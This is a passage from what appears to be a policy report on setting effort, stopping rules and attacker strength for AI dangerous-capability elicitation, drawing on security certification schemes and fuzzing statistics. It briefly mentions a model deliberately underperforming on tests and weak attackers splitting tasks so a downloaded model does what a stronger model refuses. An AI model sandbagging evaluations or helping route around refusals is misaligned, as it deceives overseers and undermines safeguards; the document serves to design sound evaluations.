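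A rule could also require evaluators to report the score at several levels of effort, such as after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and after each fine-tuning run. If the score rose from 40% to 55% at the last step, the budget probably held the result down. If it stayed at 55% over the last two steps, more of the same effort would probably add little. Reporting these scores takes almost no extra work, because the logs of 100 attempts already include the first 10. The exact minimum would also matter less, since readers could estimate what a larger budget would have achieved.

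### HAWK and the end of person-hours

All the security schemes above assume that people do most of the work. A case from cryptography shows why this no longer holds. HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that would resist attack by quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that one of its models, working with a single researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing.

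If the researcher had worked all 60 hours, the project would have used seven and a half person-days. That is half of ANSSI's minimum workload for a CSPN evaluation, which covers much more ordinary products. An auditor who counted only person-days would have rejected the test as too small, although it found what two years of review had missed. At $100 an hour, the computing budget would have paid for 1,000 hours of human work, or 125 person-days.

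The case is only a limited guide to how much effort is enough. HAWK was a published mathematical design, which a model can study without waiting for access to a live system. It is also a single success, and the same budget might find nothing in another scheme. The length of the earlier review doesn't show how many hours the experts spent on it. But the case does show that the amount of work done in a person-hour can now vary greatly with how much computing the person directs.

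Elicitation has the same problem, because evaluators can use AI agents to write prompts, build tools and sort through failed runs. One engineer with a large computing budget may try more methods in a week than a team of five could try by hand in a month. Under a rule that required five engineers for a month, the team's test would still count as more thorough. Evaluators should therefore record human time and computing costs separately, and state which model did the automated work, since the same budget might achieve much less with an older model.

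A minimum amount of human time is still worth keeping, because an agent that searches for better prompts may use its whole budget on small variations of one idea, or report a success caused by a fault in the test. Someone has to read a sample of the runs and decide whether to change the approach. A rule could require a named engineer to review a fixed number of failed runs, perhaps 50, after each major change of method. Auditors could check those reviews in the logs, however many agents were used.

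## When to stop, and what a test that finds nothing shows

A minimum budget tells evaluators how long they must search, but they also need to know when they have searched enough. Weissman wanted the test plan to settle this before work began, and he lists five events that can complete a penetration test:

- The team finds a set number of flaws.
- The team has worked for a set time.
- The team reaches a dummy target, such as a planted file, without authorisation.
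- The team violates the security policy badly enough.
- The money and other resources run out.

A team that finds its quota of flaws, reaches the target or breaks the policy has shown that the system is weak, and nobody needs statistics to interpret the result. A test that ends because time or money ran out may have found nothing. According to Weissman, tests most often end because the money runs out.

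He argues that a dummy target, like the one in the test that set off the endless printing loop, makes a team prepare and debug a single break-in when it could be looking for more flaws. An AI test built around one showpiece task has the same drawback, because engineers can spend weeks getting the model through that task and learn little about how it does on others.

### Stopping when the money runs out

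The testers in the 1976 IBM study ran out of time while they were still confirming about one flaw per hour each, so their total reflects the length of the study more than the number of flaws in the system.

In Weissman's experience, a full-length test of a system in one of the weaker grades takes four people six months. They write down about 1,000 suspected flaws, check the 400 with the highest priority and confirm 50 to 100. That is one confirmed flaw every one or two person-weeks, far slower than in the 1976 study, and it leaves about 600 suspected flaws unchecked. Those are less promising, but if only 2% of them were real, the system would still have 12 flaws that the team had already thought of, plus any that it hadn't.

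### No successes in 100 attempts

If a model fails the same task 100 times, it may be unable to do the task, or it may succeed occasionally and the evaluators were unlucky. Evaluators can't use statistics to tell which is true, but they can calculate an upper bound on how often the model succeeds.

If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% ceiling is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, which treats the same problem in small medical trials, gives the exact solution as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 100 attempts this is 2.95%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the ceiling is roughly 3/n for more than about 30 attempts. This shortcut is known as the rule of three.

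The next table also gives the chance that evaluators would see at least one success from a model that succeeds in 1% of attempts.

| Attempts | Ceiling on the success rate if all fail | Chance of seeing a 1% ability at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 26% |
| 100 | 3% | 63% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Over 99.9% |

With 100 attempts, then, evaluators would miss a 1% ability more than a third of the time.

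Drug companies use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in their trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that regulatory guidance requires it. The rule can make a side effect seem more common than it is, because a small trial gives a high upper limit even for something that never happens. This would be useful in AI testing, because a developer that made only ten attempts and found nothing would have to report an upper limit of 26%, and could lower it only by testing more.

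The ceiling still depends on the quality of the search. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no recorded side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Evaluators who run a model 1,000 times with a poor prompt and find nothing get a ceiling of 0.3% that applies only to that prompt.

A low upper bound on the success rate may also be less reassuring than it looks, because attackers can try repeatedly too. If the true success rate is 3%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts and can recognise a success has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. So even if evaluators fail 100 times, an equally persistent attacker might still be likely to succeed. To show with 95% confidence that this attacker has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the evaluators would need about 5,800 failures in a row.

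Evaluators must also count tasks separately from attempts, because one hundred failures at one task are evidence about that task only. Suppose they choose 20 tasks at random from a large collection, and the model fails all five attempts at each. They have made 100 attempts but sampled only 20 tasks, so the ceiling on the share of the collection that the model could solve within five attempts is about 14%.

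A regulator could choose the ceiling first and then calculate how many attempts it requires. At $25 per attempt, the price in the earlier hacking example, a 1% ceiling would cost about $7,500 per task and a 0.1% ceiling about $75,000. For 40 tasks, the totals would be $300,000 and $3 million. The lower ceiling may be worth the money for a few tasks where a rare success would be disastrous, but hardly for all of them.

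### Findings that appear only once

The rule of three uses only the number of failures. Software testers have a measure that uses more of the evidence. They apply it to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds another program huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether any crash it.

Fuzzing requirements can also leave the amount of effort unstated. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Marcel Böhme (2018) recalls meeting a company whose fuzzer helps certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, so individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

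Böhme took his alternative from ecology. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares a fuzzer to an ecologist catching insects in a rainforest. The ecologist will never catch every species, but the catch gives some idea of how many are missing. There are probably many more to find if many species have turned up only once, and probably few if every species has turned up dozens of times.

Under the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next attempt reveals something new is roughly the number of findings seen exactly once, divided by the number of attempts. The estimate is named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who worked together on breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher (The Fuzzing Book, *When To Stop Fuzzing*).

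It works because an attempt picked at random from the records can be treated as if it were the next one. That attempt would reveal something new only if its finding appears nowhere else in the records. The share of attempts for which this is true is the number of findings seen exactly once divided by the total number of attempts.

Böhme ran a popular fuzzer on a widely used image library for a week. He counted each distinct path an input took through the library's code as a finding.

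| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 |

A tester who looked only at the time since the last discovery would have been inclined to stop after 12 hours and to continue after 24, when the opposite would have been right. Böhme found that this interval could change by a factor of up to 10,000 several times a minute. The Good–Turing estimate was much steadier.

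A crash would also have counted as a new finding, so the chance of a crash on the next input can't be higher than the chance of finding anything new. Based on the first 12 hours, the rule of three gives a much lower ceiling for crashes alone, about 0.05 in a million. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for judging whether the test is still finding anything new.

Evaluators could use it in the same way. Suppose a model has failed in all 400 attempts to break into a practice network. The evaluators sort the attempts by main attack method and find 30 methods, 12 of which the model tried only once. The chance that the next attempt will use a new method is about 12/400, or 3%. If another 400 attempts leave only two methods that the model has tried only once, the estimate falls to 2/800, or 0.25%, and the evaluators have little reason to keep running the same set-up.

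The result depends on how the evaluators sort the attempts. The estimate is always 100% if they treat every transcript as different, and it will quickly fall to zero if they use three broad categories. They should therefore define the categories before the runs, and a second person should sort a sample without seeing the first person's answers.

The Good–Turing estimate can also be far too high when one attempt produces many findings at once. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give the example of a program whose 100th test input is the first to reach a rarely used section, where it runs more than 1,000 new pieces of code. The estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the attempts that contain at least one unique finding, which gives 3/100, or 3%. On eight real programs, testers who used the older estimate to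 decide when to stop would have wasted seven times as much time as those who used the new one. An AI agent that gets into a new machine may likewise show ten new behaviours in one run, and evaluators should count that run once.

### When testers adapt

Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that neither the method nor the target changes. Skilled testers break at least one of these assumptions, because they learn from their failures and try something else.

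Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, studied fuzzers that adapt similarly, using the results of earlier inputs to choose later ones. Such a fuzzer becomes more likely to find a given error as it runs, so the standard estimates understate the remaining risk "systematically and substantially". A tester who relied on them might have to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety. Unlike counting bundled findings separately, which only wastes time, this error gives false reassurance.

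The estimates for the image library show signs of the same error. The figures after 24 hours imply that the fuzzer could reach about 5,200 paths in total, but it had found 5,392 by the end of the week. In the first ten minutes, the fuzzer had run 70.5% of the library's code, and a forecast from the data so far predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes. It reached 83.3%, a jump that Böhme attributes to the fuzzer's adaptation.

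Elicitation can produce similar jumps. Suppose a model fails 200 times, an engineer fixes the way it reads error messages, and it fails another 50 times. The first 200 failures came from a set-up that no longer exists, so the ceiling on the new set-up's success rate must be calculated from the last 50 alone, and is about 6%. Pooling all 250 attempts would give 1.2%, which is far too low. No formula can account for an improvement that nobody has tried yet. A second team with its own methods is a better check. Weissman notes that some systems do get several independent teams, and that confidence rises if they find only a few minor flaws.

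Attempts that share a fault are not independent. If the model's command-line tool is broken, 100 failures amount to one observation of a broken tool. One attempt can also affect the next, for example when an agent leaves a file that a later run finds. Böhme suggests restoring the program and its whole environment to the same state before each test, and evaluators can do this by starting every run on a fresh virtual machine.

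Even a frozen model can behave differently from one service to another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a provider may compress the model or limit how much text it can read at once, and that evaluators may not notice the damage in their overall scores. It recommends first checking a few results against published ones. Otherwise, evaluators may mistake failures caused by a faulty copy for limits of the model itself.

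The calculations also cover only behaviour that the testers can trigger and recognise. Böhme's example is a fuzzer for phone apps that cannot simulate a low battery and so will never trigger a flaw that depends on one. Similarly, testing an agent without a web browser cannot show what it could do with one, and an automatic grader that rejects an unusual but correct answer will record a success as a failure. If the model deliberately underperformed, the figures would also be meaningless, however many attempts the evaluators made.

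### Fixed budgets

A fixed budget is the simplest stopping rule for elicitation, and auditors can easily check it. But the British AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that fixed-budget tests can systematically underestimate what the most advanced agents can do, especially with newer models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the gains from a larger token budget vary sharply between benchmarks, so a budget that is generous for one test may be too small for another.

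A developer can game the rule by choosing the budget after a pilot. If the model starts to solve tasks at about 10 million tokens per attempt, a limit of 8 million would hide that ability but look like an ordinary round number. The evaluators should fix the budget before the pilot or disclose the pilot's results. The network recommends a stronger version, preregistration, in which the evaluators write, review and approve the planned experiments and a draft report before they start work with the model.

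A log of when each success occurred would show if a budget was too small. Suppose two teams each spend 40 engineer-days and get the model to solve 22 tasks. Over successive ten-day periods, the model solves 14, 6, 2 and 0 new tasks for the first team, and 6, 5, 6 and 5 for the second. Like the testers in 1976, the second team was still making steady progress when it ran out of time, so its score of 22 is probably well below what the model can do.

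AISI's tool, optstop, makes the budget more flexible by ending repeat runs of a task, or a whole group of tasks, once the estimated score is precise enough or has stopped changing. Otherwise it uses the full planned budget. In tests on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. It requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, since a single rare success may be what the evaluators are looking for. It also records why it stopped each time, which an auditor could check. But optstop only assesses whether evaluators have measured the current set-up well enough, so they still have to decide whether to build a better one.

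### Plateaus

A plateau rule ends the work when further improvements stop raising the score. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues give a version that an auditor could check, in which fuzzing stops when the fuzzer reaches fewer than, say, ten new branches of the code in 15 minutes. An equivalent for elicitation might be to stop after three successive improvements, each taking at least two engineer-days, have together raised the score by less than three percentage points.

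The test must be large enough to detect such a change. If a model succeeds in about 40% of 100 runs, chance alone will typically move the score by about five points, so a three-point rule would mostly reflect luck. With 2,500 runs, chance will typically move the score by only about one point.

An engineer could game a plateau rule by rewording the prompt three times, recording three tiny gains and stopping before trying fine-tuning. Even an honest team can reach a false plateau, because people tend to try variations on what they already know. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* warns that where a larger budget brings only small gains, other tools or a different allocation of compute might still bring larger ones.

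To expose this, the evaluators could start by listing the methods they intend to try, in order of expected benefit, and later explain any they skip. The three improvements should come from different families, such as prompting, tools and fine-tuning. The evaluators also need to keep a record of the settings they discarded, as the network recommends. The AI Security Institute already has its researchers report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. An auditor could use the same reports to tell whether a plateau came after serious work or after three versions of one prompt.

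### Thresholds

Evaluators can also stop when the model crosses a threshold the developer or regulator has set, such as solving half of a set of hacking tasks. This resembles Weissman's "sufficient" violation of the security policy. Stopping there can save a lot of money, because the developer must then apply its safeguards whatever the final score. But the score at that point is only a minimum, so the evaluators may have to continue if a higher threshold would require stricter safeguards.

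A score can also cross a threshold by luck. A model that solves 40% of such tasks on average has about a 24% chance of solving at least 10 of 20 in one set. If the evaluators try five sets, it has about a 75% chance of doing so at least once. They can check a surprising result on fresh tasks, but should treat the model as over the threshold in the meantime.

A developer could exploit the same fluctuations by running several sets and reporting one with a low score. It could also stop when the model has solved nine tasks, or move the threshold after seeing early results. An auditor would need a dated copy of the threshold and a list of every run, including the abandoned ones. The list should come from the servers that ran the model, because a developer could leave runs out of its own summary.

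Under a threshold rule alone, evaluators would never stop testing a model that stays below the threshold, so the rule needs to be combined with the other two. Evaluators could stop as soon as the model crosses the threshold, and otherwise continue until they have spent the minimum budget and the score has plateaued. A maximum budget would limit the cost. If the money ran out while the score was still rising, the evaluators would have to report that, and the developer could not cite the result as evidence that the model lacks the capability.

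## Rating the strength of the attacker

How hard evaluators should search depends on the attacker they stand in for. If 100 attempts to elicit a capability fail, the model may be safe from someone who gives up after ten, but not from a group that will make 10,000. The Common Criteria, the certification scheme for security products, scores the difficulty of attacks. Evaluators give an attack points for the time, skill and other resources it needs, and the total is its attack potential. A product fails if an attack works against it and needs no more attack potential than the product claims to resist.

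### Five factors

Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) sets out the factors:

- Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out.
- Expertise means general skill. A proficient person knows how products of this type behave, while an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and how people devise new attacks. "Multiple experts" applies when different steps need experts in strictly different fields, such as cryptography and hardware.
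- Knowledge of the target means information about this particular product. The developer shares restricted information under non-disclosure agreements, keeps sensitive information within certain teams and tells only a few individuals critical information.
- Window of opportunity means access. Easy access takes less than a day and fewer than ten copies of the product, and moderate access takes less than a month and fewer than 100 copies. Anything more is difficult.
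- Equipment ranges from tools that anyone can download to machines that somebody must build specially.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for a fortnight and 4 for a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
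| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

Some attacks need more access than anyone could get. If a system changes its key every week and the attack takes two weeks, evaluators treat the attack as impossible, whatever it scores on the other factors. One factor can also substitute for another. For example, better equipment can save time. Evaluators then score the less expensive combination. They don't score motivation separately, because it is hard to measure and mainly affects how much skill and money an attacker is willing to use.

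The total places the attack in a band. The developer chooses one of five levels of vulnerability analysis, VAN.1 to VAN.5, and the evaluators check whether any working attack falls in a band that is too low for that level.

| Points | Attack potential needed | Levels that a product with this weakness can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | VAN.1 and VAN.2 |
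| 14–19 | Moderate | VAN.1 to VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | VAN.1 to VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | All five |

VAN.1 and VAN.2 require a product to resist Basic attackers, VAN.3 Enhanced-Basic, VAN.4 Moderate and VAN.5 High. If evaluators break a product with an attack rated at 21 points, the product fails VAN.5 but could pass VAN.4.

The level also affects how evaluators search for flaws. For VAN.1 and VAN.2, they need to know about flaws reported in public bulletins and security mailing lists. From VAN.3 upwards, they must also search conference papers and university theses, and at VAN.4 and VAN.5 they must plan their analysis in advance and describe the method. An AI rule could similarly let evaluators who represent a casual user try only well-known prompting tricks, but require those who represent a state to search the research literature.

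### Guessing a four-digit code

The methodology's worked example is an attack on a numeric code that protects computer terminals in public places. Users choose four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no sequences such as 7654. In the worst case, a user chooses only four digits, which allows 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 codes. Removing the 14 sequences leaves 5,026, so an attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average.

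A terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong guess, but it resets its count after five minutes. An attacker can therefore make five guesses every five minutes without locking it, and will find the code in about 42 hours. That is between a day and a week, which earns one point. The attack requires no expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment, so its total under the methodology is 1.

But it also describes access to the terminal as easy, which should add a point. Easy access lasts less than a day, though, and this attack takes 42 hours. An evaluator could defend a total of 1, 2 or 5, depending on whether the access counts as unlimited, easy or moderate. The choice makes no difference here because all three totals fail every level. It would matter for an attack near the edge of a band.

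If the developer changes the terminal so that it keeps a record of wrong guesses for a day, an attacker at one terminal can make only five guesses a day and needs about 503 days. That time alone scores 19 points, enough to pass VAN.3. But the lock applies to each terminal separately, so an attacker who spreads the guesses over 100 terminals finishes in about five days and again scores one point for time. A limit on how often each account can query an AI model has the same weakness if an attacker can open 100 accounts.

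### Finding an attack and repeating it

The general method produces one total for the whole attack. The smartcard version, which ENISA publishes for European certification, scores two stages separately and then adds them. In the first stage, someone discovers the attack, proves it works and writes step-by-step instructions, called a script. In the second, a different attacker uses the script on another card.

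| Factor | Points for finding | Points for repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Time: under an hour / a day / a week / a month / longer | 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 / 5 | 0 / 3 / 4 / 6 / 8 |
| Expertise: layman / proficient / expert / multiple experts | 0 / 2 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 |
| Knowledge: public / restricted / sensitive / critical | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 | 0 / 2 / 3 / 5 |
| Cards needed: under 10 / under 30 / under 100 / more | 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 |
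| Equipment: none / standard / specialised / bespoke / multiple bespoke | 0 / 1 / 3 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 / 8 |
| Special test cards: public / restricted / sensitive / critical | 0 / 2 / 5 / 9 | Not allowed |

The table omits a few rarer ratings, such as an extra step for attacks that take more than four months. A card can pass VAN.1 or VAN.2 only if any successful attack on it scores at least 16 points. The minimum is 21 points for VAN.3, 25 for VAN.4 and 31 for VAN.5.

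For example, in three weeks an expert might find an attack using restricted information, specialised equipment and a few cards. Finding it scores 3 + 5 + 2 + 3 = 13 points. Within a day, a proficient attacker with the script and similar equipment can repeat it, which adds 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 points. The total is 22, so the card can pass VAN.3.

Once other people know the method well, the certification body can declare it mature. The time and expertise spent inventing it then no longer count towards the score. If a proficient attacker can adapt the mature method to this card within a day, finding it adds only 1 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 8 points. The total for the unchanged card drops to 17, so it can pass only VAN.2.

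The second stage, repeating the attack, sometimes earns no points. This happens when the first attacker extracts a master key that every card shares and includes it in the script. ENISA assumes that the first attacker shares everything, and admits that this is pessimistic when criminal groups are rivals. The assumption is safer for AI, because researchers and hobbyists routinely publish ways to get more out of models. A fine-tuned copy of a downloadable model is also much like the master key, because everybody else can download it once one skilled person has trained it.

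Falling scores also affect what evaluators should report. A product does not fail because of an attack that needs more than the claimed attacker has, but evaluators list the attack as a residual vulnerability. CSEC, Sweden's certification body, tells its evaluators in *Scheme Note 22* (2020) that they need to list only attacks in the next band up, since they will seldom even recognise much harder ones. AI evaluators should list every method that worked, however demanding, because publication could soon make it easy. CSEC also says that evaluators should search the public databases again if 30 days pass between the vulnerability assessment and the final report. AI evaluators could likewise check for new elicitation methods shortly before a model's release and try the promising ones.

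### Disputes over points

The Common Criteria methodology states that its points are "not mathematically proven", and it lets evaluators choose an intermediate value when a factor falls near a boundary. Small differences in judgement can change the verdict. For example, if an attack takes one month with specialised equipment, public information and unlimited access, an evaluator who thinks it needs an expert will score it 14 and the product can pass VAN.3, but one who thinks a proficient person could do it will score it 11 and the product will fail.

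ENISA has tried to narrow this gap. It rates attackers as proficient if they can follow existing procedures and adjust the settings, and as experts if they can adapt a complex attack or invent one. It also sorts equipment mainly by purchase price, with limits of €10,000 for standard equipment and €200,000 for specialised equipment. Auditors can check a price much more easily than they can agree on whether something is "readily available". The laboratory must justify each value, and the developer can challenge it. If they cannot agree, the certification body decides.

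The smartcard method also causes problems when people use it on products it was not designed for, which they do because few other methods are widely accepted. O'Donoghue (2026) describes these problems in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, written for an industry body that certifies secure components in phones and other devices. The method gives points for the number of cards an attacker destroys and for the difficulty of removing a chip's packaging, neither of which matters in an attack over the internet. Many cards share secret keys, so one broken card can endanger a whole class of them. A phone usually has its own key, and the larger danger is an attack that scales to millions of phones.

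The method also handles chains of weaknesses poorly. O'Donoghue describes an attack on the protected area of a phone's processor that combined four vulnerabilities. Each took one expert a week to a month with standard equipment, and he gives each 6 to 8 points for the finding stage, though ENISA's table gives 8 or 9. His four scores add up to 24 to 32 points, but ENISA's rule is to score the whole path once. Under that rule, a few months of work by one expert with standard equipment scores only about 11 points for finding. With perhaps 2 more for repeating, the attack would fall below the lowest band, even though O'Donoghue reports that successful remote attacks of this kind are rare.

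His slides list AI agents as a new topic under elapsed time. The attack on HAWK took a model and one researcher 60 hours, which scores one point for time in the general table. The same attack would score 19 if a person needed more than six months to find it. Either score could be right for its attacker, but a table that counts only the human's time will give high scores to attacks that now take little effort.

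O'Donoghue's slides also propose a simpler scale for software. Software that resists low attacks can withstand somebody with little expertise on the target, limited time and public tools. Medium attackers have significant expertise and adapt their own tools, and advanced attackers have high expertise and significant time. This scale fits software better, but it brings back the original problem because it doesn't put numbers on "limited" and "significant".

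### Two attackers in the EU Code

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker fairly exactly. Its glossary defines "non-state external threats" as operations by a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals. The group spends several months and up to €1 million on the operation, and starts with major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target organisation.

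This definition belongs to the rules on protecting models from theft. The elicitation clause has no similar description of the relevant misuse actor, so one developer could assume a team with a million euros, another could assume a teenager, and both could claim to have matched that actor.

The ten professionals would rank high in the Common Criteria table. If "several months" means three, the group would score 10 for time, 6 for expertise and perhaps 7 for equipment, for a total of 23, which is rated High. With five months and experts in different fields, it would score 30. The Code therefore has developers defend against a strong attacker but lets them choose a much weaker one to test for.

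Evaluators should not copy the glossary definition into every elicitation test, because someone who wants help making a poison may work alone and have very little money. But the definition is relevant when somebody steals the weights. If a developer's security can stop ten professionals with €1 million, outsiders who get past it will probably be stronger than that. Evaluators should then assume at least ten professionals, with a new budget to spend on the stolen model.

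Developers report some of the resources they give a model in tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares the Code's elicitation clause with developers' practices, mentions flexible token limits in cyber tests. It also mentions "pass@5" results, which count a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds, in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Readers can't tell whether five attempts are enough without knowing how many the misuse actor could make and check.

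### A score for elicitation

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* already names most of the resources that an elicitation score would need. The following table groups them into five factors. The points are a starting proposal that a regulator would have to adjust after trials.

| Factor | 0 points | 2 points | 5 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Copies published prompts | Follows a published fine-tuning recipe | Adapts recipes and builds tools | Invents new methods, with experts in several fields |
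| Computing, at market prices | Up to €1,000 | Up to €10,000 | Up to €1 million | More |
| Data | Public | Up to 1,000 new examples | Up to 100,000 new examples | More, or secret data |
| Model access | Open to anyone | Service with identity checks | Contract with the developer | Stolen weights |
| Time | Up to one week | Up to one month | Up to six months | Longer |

Suppose two engineers test a model that customers can fine-tune through an online service once they pass an identity check. At first the model solves 4 of 20 hacking tasks. The engineers spend three weeks building a better tool and writing 2,000 example solutions, and they use €6,000 of computing. The model then solves 12 of the tasks.

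They also estimate that, once the tool and the examples had been published, a second person would need a weekend to follow the instructions and €400 for one training run. The developer's risk scenario describes a student who can follow a recipe, pass the identity check and spend a month and €1,000 on the project.

| Factor | Finding the method | Repeating it | The student's resources |
|---|---|---|---|
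| Skill | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Computing | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Data | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Model access | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Time | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 4 | 6 |

The student could not have found the method but could repeat it, so the 12 solved tasks count as within the student's reach once anyone publishes the method. The smartcard version would add the first two totals to make 20, which hides the difference between finding a method and repeating it, so an AI rule should keep the two totals separate. Evaluators who represent a weak attacker also need more skill than that attacker, because someone stronger may find a method and pass it on.

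The rule must also compare each factor separately. If it compared only totals, a developer could exceed the student's 6 points by giving its evaluators seven months, worth 8 points, and nothing else. Common Criteria evaluators can use a sum because they are rating an attack that already works. A rule that sets the strength of a test has to ensure that the evaluators have every resource the attacker would have.

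Auditors could check four of the factors from invoices, data files, contracts and dated logs. Skill is harder to check, but evaluators could give the instructions to a person with the student's background and see whether the method works for them. Smartcard laboratories often estimate the repeating stage without carrying it out. Carrying it out would take little effort in this case, although no one should try it with a recipe for a pathogen.

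Evaluators often have better access to a model than attackers do, so the access factor needs an extra rule. ENISA addresses a similar problem with its factor for special test cards, which have some protections switched off or contain secrets known to the laboratory. The laboratory calculates one score for an attacker who has such a card, adding points for how closely the developer guards it, and another for an attacker without one. The lower score usually counts. An AI evaluator who finds a capability in a version without refusals could also compare two routes. If an attacker could get the same help from the public version by spending a month adapting known tricks, that route would score 5 for skill and 2 for time, a total of 7. Stealing the weights would score 8 for access alone, so the score of 7 would count.

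### When the weak attacker has a capable model

Fixed descriptions of attackers also go out of date as tools improve. The Common Criteria methodology notes that attackers usually need expertise to use equipment well, but that this changes when someone creates a tool that needs little expertise and distributes it freely. A capable AI model that anyone can download is such a tool.

Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, judges that existing models are capable enough to be useful to attackers and can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. Such models could greatly lower an attack's score. An attack that took a proficient person two months with public information, standard equipment and unlimited access scores 3 + 7 = 10, so a product with that weakness could pass VAN.2. If a layman with a downloaded model can carry out the same attack in a week, it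 scores 1 and the product fails.

A cheap open model can also help a weak attacker with elicitation. It can write the fine-tuning code, produce training examples and suggest new prompts for a stronger model. It may also do the parts of a task that the stronger model refuses, leaving only harmless-looking questions for that model. Evaluators who test one model with no outside help would miss this. The rule could require evaluators to use the most capable open model that the misuse actor could download and afford to run on the first day of the test, and to name it in the report. An auditor could check the choice against release dates and public benchmark scores.

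Better open models also change what a result means. If the downloadable model already solves 11 of the 20 hacking tasks, a new model that solves 12 adds little to what the student can do. Evaluators should therefore run both on the same tasks. They can't tell from this comparison whether 11 was already too many.

### Naming the adversary without points

PTES uses example activities to describe how strong an attacker the tester should imitate. Its three levels of research before an attack are labelled "compliance driven", "best practice" and "state sponsored", and many of the activities it lists have level numbers. Finding the addresses of a company's offices is level 1, while searching court records and political donations belongs to levels 2 and 3. A client who paid for level 2 can at least ask to see the court records. Other activities, such as listing business partners, are assigned to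 all three levels, so the numbers don't show how much more a level 3 tester should do.

A catalogue of elicitation methods could use the same kind of labels. Well-known prompting tricks might be level 1, fine-tuning from a published recipe level 2, and a custom-built tool with new training data level 3. Evaluators testing at a given level would have to try every method at that level and below, or explain each omission. The catalogue would need frequent updates, because methods move down a level when somebody publishes an easy version.

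Under the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a threat intelligence provider studies which real attackers might target a bank, why and by what methods, and gives each attacker a severity score. The provider then writes at least three scenarios for the attackers with the highest scores. One scenario must include an interruption of service, one a corruption of data and one a leak of confidential information. The authority's test manager has to approve the provider's report, so the bank cannot simply pick a weak attacker.

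One of the three scenarios may be a "scenario-X", which does not have to rest on evidence of past attacks and can use techniques that the provider expects but nobody has seen yet. Such scenarios would be especially useful for AI, and one in three may be too few, because the record of serious misuse is short and a report based only on past cases would mostly describe older models.

The ECB also accepts that testers can't fully imitate criminals, because testers must obey the law and meet deadlines, while real attackers may prepare for months. The bank can make up for this by giving the testers information that an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time. If they still get stuck, the bank can give them a "leg-up", such as a login to the internal network, so that they can test the next part of its defences. A leg-up should not hand over the final target or switch off a security control,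 and the parties record each one.

Leg-ups would solve a common problem in tests of AI agents. Suppose a hacking task has five steps and the agent always fails at the second, where it has to guess a password. It scores zero, and the evaluator doesn't learn whether it could have done the last three. The evaluator could instead supply the password, record the help and let the agent continue. If the agent then completes the remaining steps, the report should state that it did four of the five alone, because a person who can guess or buy passwords would have little trouble with the step it failed.

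## Recording what was tested: OSSTMM and the flaw hypothesis method

Evaluators who imitate the right attacker still have to show what they tried. Under both OSSTMM and Weissman's flaw hypothesis method, testers are supposed to record failed attacks and anything they did not get to, as well as the attacks that succeeded. OSSTMM also turns part of this record into a single score, which has drawn much more criticism than the record itself.

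### What OSSTMM testers write down

ISECOM's *OSSTMM 3* (2010) asks testers to keep track of the targets, the parts of each target they tested, the controls they found and what they did not test. A control is a protective measure, such as a password prompt or a monitored log.

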